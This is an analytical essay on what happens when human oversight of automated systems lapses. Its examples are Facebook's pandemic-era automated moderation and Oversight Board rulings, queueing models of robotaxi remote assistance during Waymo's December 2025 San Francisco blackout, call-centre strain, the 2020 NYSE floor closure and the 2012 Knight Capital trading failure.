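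The user appealed to Facebook without success, then took the case to the Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions on individual posts. According to the Board's ruling, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Facebook learned of its mistake only through the Board. The company restored the post in early December, after the campaign had ended. The ruling does not establish whether anyone at Facebook read the appeal, and the Board wrote that the post was removed "potentially without human review or appeal".

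Facebook asked the Board to drop the case because the post was back online. It also argued that the Board should consider the outcome, not whether a machine or a person had reached it. The Board rejected the request and treated the method as central. It found that the mistake indicated a "lack of proper human oversight", and that inaccurate automation of a rule about female nipples would mostly affect women.

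The Board told Facebook to let users appeal automated nudity removals to a human reviewer and to publish how many automated removals reviewers reversed. It also recommended continuously auditing a representative sample of automated removals. Such an audit would find mistakes that users never appealed, so it would have kept working when appeals stopped, provided Facebook kept some reviewers to do it.

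The Board said the cause was the software's failure to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. Meta denied this in its *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. It said it could not exempt every post that mentions the disease, because some users add such phrases to get banned nudity past its filters. It blamed a shortage of examples, since breast cancer posts are very rare compared with posts that break the nudity rules.

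Meta added that it typically automates removals only when the software is at least as accurate as its reviewers. But software can be accurate on average and still fail consistently on one kind of post. If one removal in a thousand is a breast cancer post, all of those removals can be wrong and reduce the classifier's precision by only 0.1 percentage points.

Meta rewrote Instagram's guidelines to mention breast cancer awareness, and in July 2021 it deployed better detection of text about the disease. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that over 30 days in early 2023, the improved detection sent an extra 2,500 posts to human review that the software would previously have removed. This fix depends on having reviewers. If they became unavailable again and the system removed posts it could not escalate, it would again wrongly remove breast cancer awareness posts.

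Meta made weaker commitments on appeals and auditing. It said reviewers already heard nudity appeals except when the pandemic limited capacity, and promised only to keep assessing the balance between people and automation. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self Exam* (2024) notes that Meta described the audit as work it already did but published nothing to demonstrate this.

Meta has since begun to publish an estimate that does not rely on appeals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label samples of the content the company has acted on, and that sometimes two people check an item and a third settles disagreements. This can reveal wrongful removals that nobody contests, but it still requires human labellers.

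### Other appeals and reports that went unread

Appeals also correct human reviewers' mistakes. In November 2020 a Facebook user shared a 17-minute interview in Punjabi and accused the Hindu nationalist organisation RSS of threatening Sikhs. After another user reported the post for terrorism, a reviewer wrongly removed it, and the removal triggered an automatic restriction on the user's account. Facebook told the user it could not review the decision because the pandemic had reduced its capacity.

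In the Oversight Board's *Punjabi concern over the RSS in India*, a person made the original error, and the shortage of reviewers removed the chance to correct it. Facebook explained that reviewers cannot always watch long videos in full. It restored the post after the Board selected the case, and the Board thought Facebook probably would not have restored it otherwise.

A user can receive a notice of this kind even when a moderator has reviewed the appeal. In a case about a post on the imprisonment of Abdullah Öcalan, the founder of the Kurdish militant group PKK, the user received the same explanation, but the Oversight Board found that a second moderator had reviewed the post and upheld its removal.

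Harmful posts can also stay up when no one reads the reports about them. In September 2020 an Instagram user posted a cartoon meme that questioned whether six million Jews could have died in the Holocaust. Facebook explicitly banned Holocaust denial the next month, but the post stayed up until the Oversight Board took the case more than two years later. The Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) traces six user reports about the post. Automated systems handled four of them, either by judging the post acceptable or by closing the report under "COVID-19 automation policies", which kept potentially high-risk reports open for reviewers. In May 2023, more than three years after the reviewers went home, the software closed a user's appeal under the same policies.

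More human review might not have led Meta to remove this post. Reviewers read the other two reports and left the post up both times, and Meta accepts that the second decision was wrong. Meta also had no data to give the Board on how well it enforced the ban, and its reviewers could label such posts only as hate speech, not as Holocaust denial. In Meta's *Holocaust Denial Post* (2024), the company said that it uses one label for a wider group of harmful stereotypes because this improves its classifiers. But the broad label hides how the system performs on Holocaust denial specifically.

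Meta also said that it no longer used automation to cope with pandemic staffing. It said it had changed the configuration but kept the COVID-19 label because renaming it would have been technically difficult. The emergency substitute for reviewers had become part of the normal system, with software still deciding some appeals and Meta telling users in a message that this was a standard decision.

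### The delayed cost of fewer labels

Reviewers' decisions also train the next version of the classifier, so losing reviewers can still do damage after they return. Torabi and colleagues explain that one day's labels are too few to train a classifier reliably, so engineers combine labels from recent days. The resulting classifier may miss emerging trends even when staffing is normal.

Suppose the window is 90 days long and reviewers normally supply 1,000 labels a day, so the pool holds 90,000. The supply then falls to 200 a day for 90 days. The pool shrinks to 66,000 after 30 days and to 18,000 after 90. If the reviewers return at full strength, the pool takes another 90 days to refill. The shortage of labels is therefore worst on the day the staffing problem ends, and a comparison of errors before and during the absence would miss much of the effect.

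Engineers could keep the pool full with older labels, but the classifier would then learn less about new material, such as fresh rumours about a virus. The new labels might also be unrepresentative, because Facebook prioritised the most dangerous content.

A limited search found no published measurement of this effect for 2020, either by Facebook or by outside researchers. Rosen acknowledged that August that Facebook would continue to need people to train its technology in some areas, but he did not say how much harm the shortage had done. Facebook's detection of hate speech improved during the year, but it might have improved faster with a full supply of labels. A direct test would be to train one copy of a classifier on the normal supply and another on the reduced supply, then compare their errors on the same human-labelled posts.

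## Queues for human help in call centres and robotaxi fleets

Facebook and YouTube ran short of reviewers because people went home. A system can also run short while every reviewer is at work, if too many cases need a person at the same time. Organisations can normally staff for close to average demand because cases mostly need help independently of one another. A power cut or a pandemic changes that by giving thousands of cases the same problem at once.

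### How half a fleet can stop

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, show the effect clearly because a car that needs help may stop in the road. Suppose a company runs 800 of them. Each moving car requests help once an hour, then stops until a remote agent answers. The company has 20 agents who each take a minute per request, so they can answer 20 × 60 = 1,200 requests an hour. Normal demand is at most 800 an hour. At any moment only about 13 cars are stationary, and agents are helping nearly all of them.

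Then the rate triples to three requests per moving car per hour. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would make 2,400 requests an hour, twice what the agents can answer, so a queue forms. A waiting car makes no new requests, so each car that joins the queue reduces demand by three requests an hour. The queue stops growing when the moving cars make 1,200 requests an hour. At that point 1,200 ÷ 3 = 400 cars are moving and the other 400 are waiting. The agents release 1,200 cars an hour, so each car waits 400 ÷ 1,200 of an hour, or 20 minutes.

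If demand stays normal but half the agents leave, the remaining ten can answer 600 requests an hour, which is what 600 moving cars produce. The other 200 cars wait, each for 200 ÷ 600 of an hour, or 20 minutes again.

Suppose a fleet has *N* cars, each moving car makes *r* requests per hour, and the agents can answer *C* requests per hour. When *rN* is well above *C*, the number of waiting cars settles at *N* − *C*/*r*, and each wait lasts *N*/*C* − 1/*r* hours.

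| Situation | Requests per moving car per hour | Agents' capacity per hour | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1,200 | 787 | 13 | 1 minute |
| Requests double | 2 | 1,200 | 600 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| Requests triple | 3 | 1,200 | 400 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| Half the agents leave | 1 | 600 | 600 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| Requests triple and half the agents leave | 3 | 600 | 200 | 600 | 1 hour |

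A manager who watched only waiting times could not tell a tripling of requests from the loss of half the staff, although the tripling leaves twice as many cars waiting in the road. The queue also grows faster when requests triple. Starting from an empty queue, the number of waiting cars after *t* hours is the final number multiplied by 1 − e^(−*rt*). When requests triple, 200 cars, half the final number, are waiting after 14 minutes, and 360 are waiting after 46 minutes. When half the agents leave, the queue takes 42 minutes to reach half its final length.

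Almost no queue forms until demand reaches about one and a half times its normal level, so there is little warning. At 1.6 requests an hour, 50 cars are waiting. A fleet can therefore cope well with the first hours of an emergency and then come to a standstill after a modest further rise in demand. Recovery is also slow. If the request rate returns to normal when 400 cars are waiting, the agents need about 42 minutes to clear them.

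The model leaves out some things that would make matters worse. Stationary cars block other cars, which may then need help themselves, and agents may need longer than a minute on each request in unfamiliar conditions. If each request took two minutes, this would have the same effect as losing half the agents.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Something similar happened to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune, and many traffic lights went dark.

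Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote agent that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. A check at a single failed signal takes a little of one agent's time, but when signals fail across a third of a city, hundreds of cars need the same check, and each may need it again at the next junction.

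In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals were dark by noon but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

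The smooth afternoon and sudden jam match what the model predicts when demand passes capacity, but this isn't proof, because other conditions changed at about the same time. For example, the sun set shortly before five, which may have made the junctions harder for the software to assess.

### What the 1,593 stoppages count

The company at first refused to tell regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*). In a later filing, it reported that 829 cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it confused stops with cars, which averaged about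 two stops each.

The count of 1,593 long stops is too high as a measure of the queue for help. Under the regulator's definition, a stop counts if the car could not proceed without outside assistance, but Waymo argues that only an expert review of each stop could establish this. It says that some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, most crossings would not have involved one.

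The 96% figure may understate the disruption, because a car counts as resolved whether it drove on after two minutes or forty. Waymo did not publish the durations, and its representatives declined to tell city supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

The city's records are better evidence of delay. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the shortage spread to the separate staff who helped first responders.

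A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive, and the ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire engine heading to a fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher who called about it was still on hold at 5:53 p.m., 21 minutes after the city first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. By then, Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

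The queue did not cause every obstruction that day. Firefighters had to move a Waymo out of the way at the burning substation, where the first crew arrived at 2:20 p.m., and Waymo says requests did not surge until more than two hours later. The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes during another emergency without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after a text from the mayor.

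SFMTA counted 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city concedes that it is hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, and it believes that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which stops new trips but doesn't move cars already waiting in junctions.

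### Was it really a shortage of agents?

Other explanations were plausible at first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had also knocked out cellular networks, which would have cut the cars off from their agents however many were on duty. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised that possibility and two others. The cars might have rejected the agents' advice, or Waymo's systems for ranking and assigning requests might have been weak. Smith called all of this speculation. He added that bad queue management could cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone, and that freeing one car may require moving another first.

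Waymo's explanation that requests were backlogged is more convincing than a complete loss of communications, since most of the stopped cars eventually drove on and the hotline was also overloaded. But the company has not published enough to show why the backlog became so large. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars on 17 February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. If that many were working in December and each request took a minute, they could have answered 4,200 an hour. Even if all 7,000 crossings had required a check and had happened between noon and 6 p.m., the cars would have made fewer than 1,200 requests an hour.

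So either the requests came in a short burst, or each took much longer than a minute, or most agents were busy with other cars, or Waymo assigned the work badly. The response times and the number of requests would help show which. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives also declined to give the ratio of agents to cars, even though the company had published its worldwide figures two weeks earlier.

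### More agents, fewer checks or an earlier stop

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure". He blamed Waymo's lack of capacity to help so many cars at once rather than the cars' software, and thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the company, saying the cars could have avoided the jams if allowed to cross without the extra check.

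They disagree about whether the check was worth keeping, which depends on whether agents prevented more dangerous crossings than they caused. The blackout provides almost no evidence on this. Cars that got no answer mostly stayed where they were, because holding was their fallback mode, so nobody saw what they would have done without the agents. The blackout did show how much trouble the waiting caused.

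Agents can be wrong. Markey's office describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it means that even a fleet with unlimited agents would make mistakes.

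Holding is a sensible fallback when one car needs help on a quiet street, but it is dangerous when hundreds of cars do it together, because they block ambulances and fire engines in an emergency. The earlier shutdown Koopman proposed would limit that danger but strand passengers, and it would have to come before the queue formed. That seems hard to do. According to the filing, Waymo had started to recall some cars at about 3 p.m. because its own buildings had lost power, but it kept the service open for nearly three more hours.

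### The repair and what came after

Waymo mainly chose to reduce the number of requests. By the end of January 2026, it had set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there would ask for fewer confirmations. Product manager Chinmay Jain told San Francisco supervisors that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

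In the model, if two of every three requests concerned dark signals, eliminating those requests would return the fleet to normal without extra agents. Hiring would be less efficient, because keeping up with three requests an hour from all 800 cars would take at least 40 agents, about two-thirds of whom would be idle at any moment on an ordinary day. But eliminating the requests would also deliberately leave the cars to handle dark junctions without human help. Whether that is safe depends on how often the agents had been right to hold a car back, which Waymo has not disclosed.

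Waymo says it also improved staffing. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Jain described systems that add agents as demand rises. SFCTA notes that Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and began to rank problems by priority, but that the company would not say when it would have the capacity to respond faster. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

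Two later incidents in the city strained the fleet but did not test the repair, because neither involved a mass of requests about dark signals. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that on 18 November several cars caused jams because they could not get through flooded streets.

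Waymo's response to the flood suggests that it had become quicker to withdraw cars. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), the company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It paused the service at around 11 a.m. However, the storm was forecast, which gave Waymo time to prepare that it would not have in a substation fire.

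That same week, Waymo recalled its cars because they had difficulty at junctions where police officers or city workers direct traffic by hand, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Police directed traffic this way during the December blackout. Even after the repair, a car that no longer needs permission to cross at a dark light may meet an officer whose signals it cannot interpret, and then make a mistake or ask for help again.

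### Call centres in March 2020

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines. Many Western companies also send their customer calls there, and in 2020 they discovered how quickly those workers could become unavailable. On 17 March, the day after YouTube and Facebook announced cuts in human review, the Philippine government locked down Luzon, the island that includes Manila, and suspended public transport. India, the other large centre for outsourced call centres, began a national lockdown on 25 March.

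Call-centre agents are reviewers only in a loose sense, because they mostly take over requests that a recorded menu or a bot cannot complete. But their employers faced the same obstacles to home working as Facebook's contractors. Many agents had no suitable computer or reliable internet connection at home, and clients did not want customers' financial details to leave a secured office. Meanwhile, travellers were calling to cancel flights and borrowers to delay payments, so call centres had fewer agents and more requests, the worst case in the table.

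A queue of callers also does little to slow its own growth, unlike a queue of cars. When 400 of 800 cars are stopped waiting for help, new requests fall by half, but putting 400 callers on hold hardly reduces the number of other customers who may ring. If 2,400 people call each hour and agents can answer 1,200, the queue grows by 1,200 an hour until callers hang up. Some of them will call again, which adds to demand.

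The best-known measurements come from Matthew Dixon, Ted McKenna and Gerardo de la O, who published *Supporting Customer Service Through the Coronavirus Crisis* in Harvard Business Review in April 2020. They used software to score the difficulty of about a million calls to more than 20 companies between 11 and 26 March. The share of difficult calls at the average company rose from about 10% to more than 20%. Hold times rose by as much as 34% at the worst-affected companies.

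The study shows that service got worse, but not how much of the decline was due to missing agents. It had no unaffected comparison group, and calls about lost income are harder to handle than calls about forgotten passwords, even in a fully staffed centre. The data end one day after India's lockdown began, so they contain almost nothing about its effect. Hold times can also understate the problem if they leave out callers who hung up before anyone answered. The researchers worked for Tethr, which sold the scoring software, so they had a commercial interest in the subject.

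Some companies turned to bots. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in May 2020 that traffic to IBM's Watson Assistant, a system for building chatbots, rose 40% between February and April. Google launched a virtual agent in April to answer questions about the virus. This shows that customers and companies used bots more, but not that the bots solved the problems people had been solving. Evidence on whether they did is anecdotal and comes largely from suppliers and their clients.

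The number of calls a bot handles can also exaggerate how much human work it saves. Suppose a centre receives 1,000 calls, of which 500 take an agent two minutes each and 500 take ten. If a bot completes 400 of the short ones, it removes 40% of the calls but only 13% of the work (800 of 6,000 minutes). The agents are left with a harder mix of calls, and a manager who cuts 40% of the agents will create a queue.

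### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. According to the Finance Sector Union, the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. It took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

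In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised to the staff. It conceded that the jobs were not redundant and that its assessment had not adequately considered all relevant business factors.

The claimed saving looks small compared with the job cuts. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week provide 1,710 hours of work, so 2,000 calls a week would account for all of it only if each call took about 51 minutes of staff time. If each call took ten minutes, the saving would be 333 hours, or about nine full-time jobs. The bank may have had other reasons to expect less work, but it did not publish its calculation.

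Neither side released weekly call volumes, waiting times or the share of calls that the bot completed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bot performed badly, demand rose for an unrelated reason, or the bank overestimated how much work the bot would remove. If the union described the overtime correctly, the remaining staff could not handle the calls in their normal hours, even though the bank had judged 45 of their colleagues unnecessary.

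## Trading without people on the floor or at the controls

On 23 March 2020, a week after YouTube and Facebook announced cuts in human review, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) closed its trading floor and continued to trade electronically. Stacey Cunningham (2020), the exchange's president, wrote that this had never happened in its 228-year history. Computers already handled about 80% of its trading volume, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). The closure tested whether the few hundred people who still worked on the floor made a difference to trading.

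### What people still did on the floor

Designated market makers and floor brokers worked on the trading floor. Each designated market maker is a firm responsible for a set of stocks. It must keep offering to buy and sell them, and it runs the auctions that set their prices at the start and end of the day. The firms' software did most of the routine trading, but a person could run an auction by hand. Floor brokers trade for clients such as investment funds. They could bid against one another in person, pick up information from other traders, and use order types that nobody else could.

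These people used their judgement as they traded, but they were not reviewers in the strict sense, because nobody asked them to approve or reject a computer's decisions one at a time. No written policy defined a right or wrong price, and the brokers earned money from their clients' trades. The size of any effect is therefore a poor guide to content moderation. The arrangement is still comparable, because software handled routine cases, people handled awkward ones, and the software kept running after the people left.

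NYSE rules normally required escalation from a market maker's software to a person, who had to run the auction if the price would move by more than a set limit, according to the US markets regulator, the SEC (2020). The limit was 4% for opening auctions, or 8% in volatile markets, and between 2% and 5% for closing auctions. The exchange could waive these limits for the day.

With nobody on the floor to take over, the exchange widened the price limits to 10% and suspended similar limits on volume. Suppose a stock closed at $50 and is about to open at $54.50, a rise of 9%. The old rules would normally have required a person to open it, but the new rules let the software do so alone.

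Michael Blaugrund, the exchange's chief operating officer, said in an interview that no human market maker would step in if the software still could not run an auction (Flanagan, 2020, *Trading Loses ‘Color’*). Instead, the exchange's own system ran the auction. That system could not set an opening or closing price more than 10% from a reference price, according to an NYSE guide (2020). If enough buyers wanted the $50 stock to push it to $56, the system would stop at $55 and some of them would get no shares. A market maker, by contrast, had to fill every such order.

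The exchange rarely needed this fallback. From 23 March to 16 June, its system ran between 1% and 3.2% of auctions, depending on the market maker, according to figures published by the SEC. People may have been needed more often than that before, because the wider limits let the software finish some auctions that would otherwise have gone to a person, whether or not it set a good price.

### Wider spreads and larger pricing errors

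In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) used difference-in-differences to compare NYSE stocks, which lost their floor traders when the floor closed, with stocks of similar companies on Nasdaq, a fully electronic exchange. After the closure, spreads on the NYSE stocks widened relative to those on the Nasdaq stocks. The spread is the gap between the price at which investors can buy a share and the lower price at which they can sell it, so a wider spread makes trading more expensive.

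Pricing errors, the short-lived gaps between the price of a trade and the best estimate of what the share is worth, also grew. The University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) puts the increase at 2–6%. That is modest, turning a 10-cent error into one of 10.2 to 10.6 cents, but small costs add up on an exchange that trades several billion shares a day. If a wider spread cost investors a tenth of a cent on each of three billion shares, they would lose $3 million a day.

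The 2020 working paper found the strongest effects around the opening and closing auctions, according to the extracts in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*. This is consistent with people mattering most in difficult cases. In the middle of the day, a market maker's software can adjust its prices one trade at a time, but an opening auction has to turn overnight news and orders into a single price.

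Brogaard and colleagues used the floor's two-stage reopening to find out what the floor traders had contributed. SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* reports that about 80 brokers, a quarter of the total, returned on 26 May, while the market makers stayed away. Some market makers followed on 17 June. If investors had mainly missed the brokers' special orders, trading should have improved as soon as the brokers came back. If they had missed the contact between brokers and market makers, trading should have improved most in stocks whose market makers returned in June.

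Brogaard and colleagues concluded that meeting in person passes on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch gave a second reason, that clients can give a broker some freedom in how to carry out an order. The stages were an imperfect test of either idea because even the second restored only part of the contact. In June the exchange still banned spoken bids and required people to keep their distance.

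### A better preview of the closing price

Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, studied only the closing auction during the same closure and found an improvement. The auction sets one price for each stock at 4 p.m., which many investment funds use to value their holdings.

Before the auction, the exchange publishes a running preview of the likely price and of how many shares already have both a buyer and a seller. Most investors had to submit their orders by 3:50 p.m. Floor brokers could use discretionary orders, called D-Orders, which they could add, change or cancel until ten seconds before the close. The preview did not include D-Orders until 3:55 p.m.

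Suppose an index fund orders 100,000 shares before 3:50 and ordinary investors offer 40,000. The preview shows far more buyers than sellers, so the likely price jumps. A floor broker has a client selling 60,000 shares but waits until 3:59 to enter the order. The auction then matches all 100,000 shares at an unremarkable price, and anyone who relied on the preview expected the wrong price. With the floor closed, the client would probably have to place an ordinary order by 3:50, so the preview would be right from the start.

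This is roughly what happened across the market. D-Orders fell from about 30% of closing volume to nothing, and ordinary orders placed before 3:50 rose from 50% to 70%. At about 3:55, the preview showed 84% of the final volume as matched, up from 56% before the floor closed. That share fell back to 55% when the floor reopened. The table gives Hu and Murphy's estimates of how NYSE stocks changed relative to Nasdaq stocks. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or one cent on a $100 share.

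| Measure | When the floor closed | When it reopened |
|---|---|---|
| Share of final volume matched at 3:55 | Up 28 points | Down 29 points |
| Error in the previewed price at 3:55 | Down 124 basis points | Up 104 basis points |
| Unmatched orders relative to matched volume | Down 6 points | Up 17 points |
| Gap between the closing price and the price just before it | Up 4.0 basis points | Down 1.9 basis points |

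The first three rows show improvements that largely or wholly disappeared when brokers returned. (The paper's introduction gives a slightly smaller figure for the improvement in the previewed price, 106 basis points.) But part of the increase in matched volume reflects how the exchange reported orders. Hu and Murphy's graph of matched volume uses the preview at 3:54:55, five seconds before D-Orders entered it. In their data for 2011 to 2018, adding the D-Orders that brokers had already submitted raised the matched share from 58% to 73%. So perhaps half of the 28-point improvement was due to orders that had previously existed by 3:55 but were not shown in the preview.

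The last row is less favourable. While the floor was closed, the closing price differed more from the price just before it, which could mean that the auction worked worse or that the price reflected real news. To tell these apart, Hu and Murphy checked whether the price moved back by the next morning, as it tends to after a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers. They found no statistically significant change in these reversals. The 2020 paper is therefore strong evidence that the preview became more accurate, but weak evidence that the closing price did.

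The later version of *Vestigial Tails?*, published in Management Science, instead opens its abstract with the finding that closing price changes are more likely to reverse on NYSE than on Nasdaq, and concludes that evidence from the floor closure supports a causal interpretation. This is a stronger claim about closing prices than the 2020 results support. The abstract does not repeat the 56% and 84% figures, so they are best treated as working-paper results.

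### How both results can hold

The two studies mostly measured different things. Brogaard and colleagues looked at the cost and accuracy of trades, while Hu and Murphy's clearest results concern a forecast of one price in the last minutes of the day. A broker who holds a client's order until 3:59 can help that client trade well but make the 3:55 forecast worse for everyone else.

The improvement in the preview also had more to do with the brokers' privileges than with their judgement. An exchange could let everyone change orders until the last seconds without having floor brokers, or it could keep the brokers and make them submit orders by 3:50. When only a quarter of the brokers had returned, D-Orders were already close to their earlier share of the auction (NYSE, 2020), so access to the order type evidently mattered more than the number of people using it. *NYSE Closing Auction* (Lichoulas,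 2025) reports that since August 2025 the brokers have entered D-Orders only through software that automates the process.

Hu and Murphy suggest another way to reconcile the findings. Some market-making firms also have floor trading operations, so the brokers' privileges may partly subsidise the firms' duty to offer narrow spreads during the day. If so, closing the floor would widen spreads by removing the subsidy, but it would also end the privileges that made the preview unreliable. This doesn't resolve the disagreement over auction quality, which Roesch said got worse and Hu and Murphy concluded had generally improved.

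The market turmoil of early 2020 affects both studies. Share prices fell at a historic rate until about the day the floor closed, then began to recover. The comparison with Nasdaq may not fully account for this, because Nasdaq lists more technology companies and the pandemic may have disrupted NYSE companies more. If NYSE stocks became relatively riskier after 23 March, their spreads would have widened even if the floor had stayed open, and Brogaard and colleagues would have overestimated the floor traders' value. Matching each stock with a similar one reduces this problem but cannot rule it out.

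The preview that Hu and Murphy studied may have been unusually bad during the panic and may have improved partly because the panic eased. Just before the closure, the error in the previewed price was nearly 350 basis points larger on NYSE than on Nasdaq. But the NYSE error was also large in calmer times, averaging 265 basis points in 2018. The panic also does not explain why the preview got worse again in late May, when brokers returned to a much calmer market.

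Two other factors complicate the estimates. The exchange announced the closure five days in advance, so traders could adapt early, and it widened the limits on automated auctions on the day the people left. As with YouTube's decision to remove more videos, the results reflect both the absence of people and new instructions to the software.

In a calmer period, at the end of 2006, NYSE expanded electronic trading and the floor shrank. Trading costs rose, according to Hendershott and Moulton (2007) in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*. That agrees with Brogaard and colleagues' finding on spreads, but the change was planned and also altered the electronic market. The market makers went remote again on 28 December 2020 while D-Orders stayed available, according to NYSE's *DMMs moving remote December 2020* (2020). A study of that episode could separate the value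 of having market makers on the floor from the effect of the brokers' orders.

The exchanges' own comparisons are less useful. NYSE argued during the closure that its stocks were 50 to 65 basis points less volatile than Nasdaq's "across all market conditions", and credited its mix of people and technology. But those conditions included weeks when the floor was empty, and an advantage that persists without floor traders probably has some other cause. In Markets Media's *Are Designated Market Makers Really Better in Stressed Markets?*, Nasdaq's chief economist used March 2020 data to argue the opposite. Both exchanges have a financial interest in these comparisons because they compete for listings, and Hu and Murphy estimate that D-Orders earned NYSE between $52 million and $101 million in fees in 2018.

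### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On the trading floor, people contributed information and judgement. Organisations also rely on people to stop a system that goes wrong, but the collapse of controls at Knight Capital shows how little protection this can provide. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened there on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

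The fault was in a router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight's new code for the router reused an on-off setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to track when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

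In the last days of July, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. An order for 1,000 shares would now lead the seven updated servers to buy that many, but on the eighth it would switch on Power Peg, which would keep buying after the order was filled.

From about 8:01 a.m., a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". No one acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived.

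Once trading began, senior staff saw a large and unusual position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their main monitoring tool depended entirely on someone watching it. It sounded no alarm, did not display the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had not connected the account's $2 million limit to anything that could stop the orders.

The technology team then tried to find the fault while the router was still sending orders. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. By the time Knight stopped the orders, about 45 minutes after the open, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of other stocks. It lost over $460 million.

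### People as the emergency brake

Knight's staff were at work throughout, so the episode cannot show how many errors they normally corrected. It does show that people watching a system may not be able to stop it. The staff had information that something was wrong, but they had no procedure for when to disconnect the router. They tried to diagnose the fault first, although they could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

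If Knight's losses built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million. But even an attentive person would have been too slow to enforce the account's $2 million limit. Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second at an even pace, so it would have passed the limit in less than a second. Only an automatic limit could have acted in time. People would still have been useful for deciding whether the limit had halted a real fault or a legitimate burst of trading, and when to restart.

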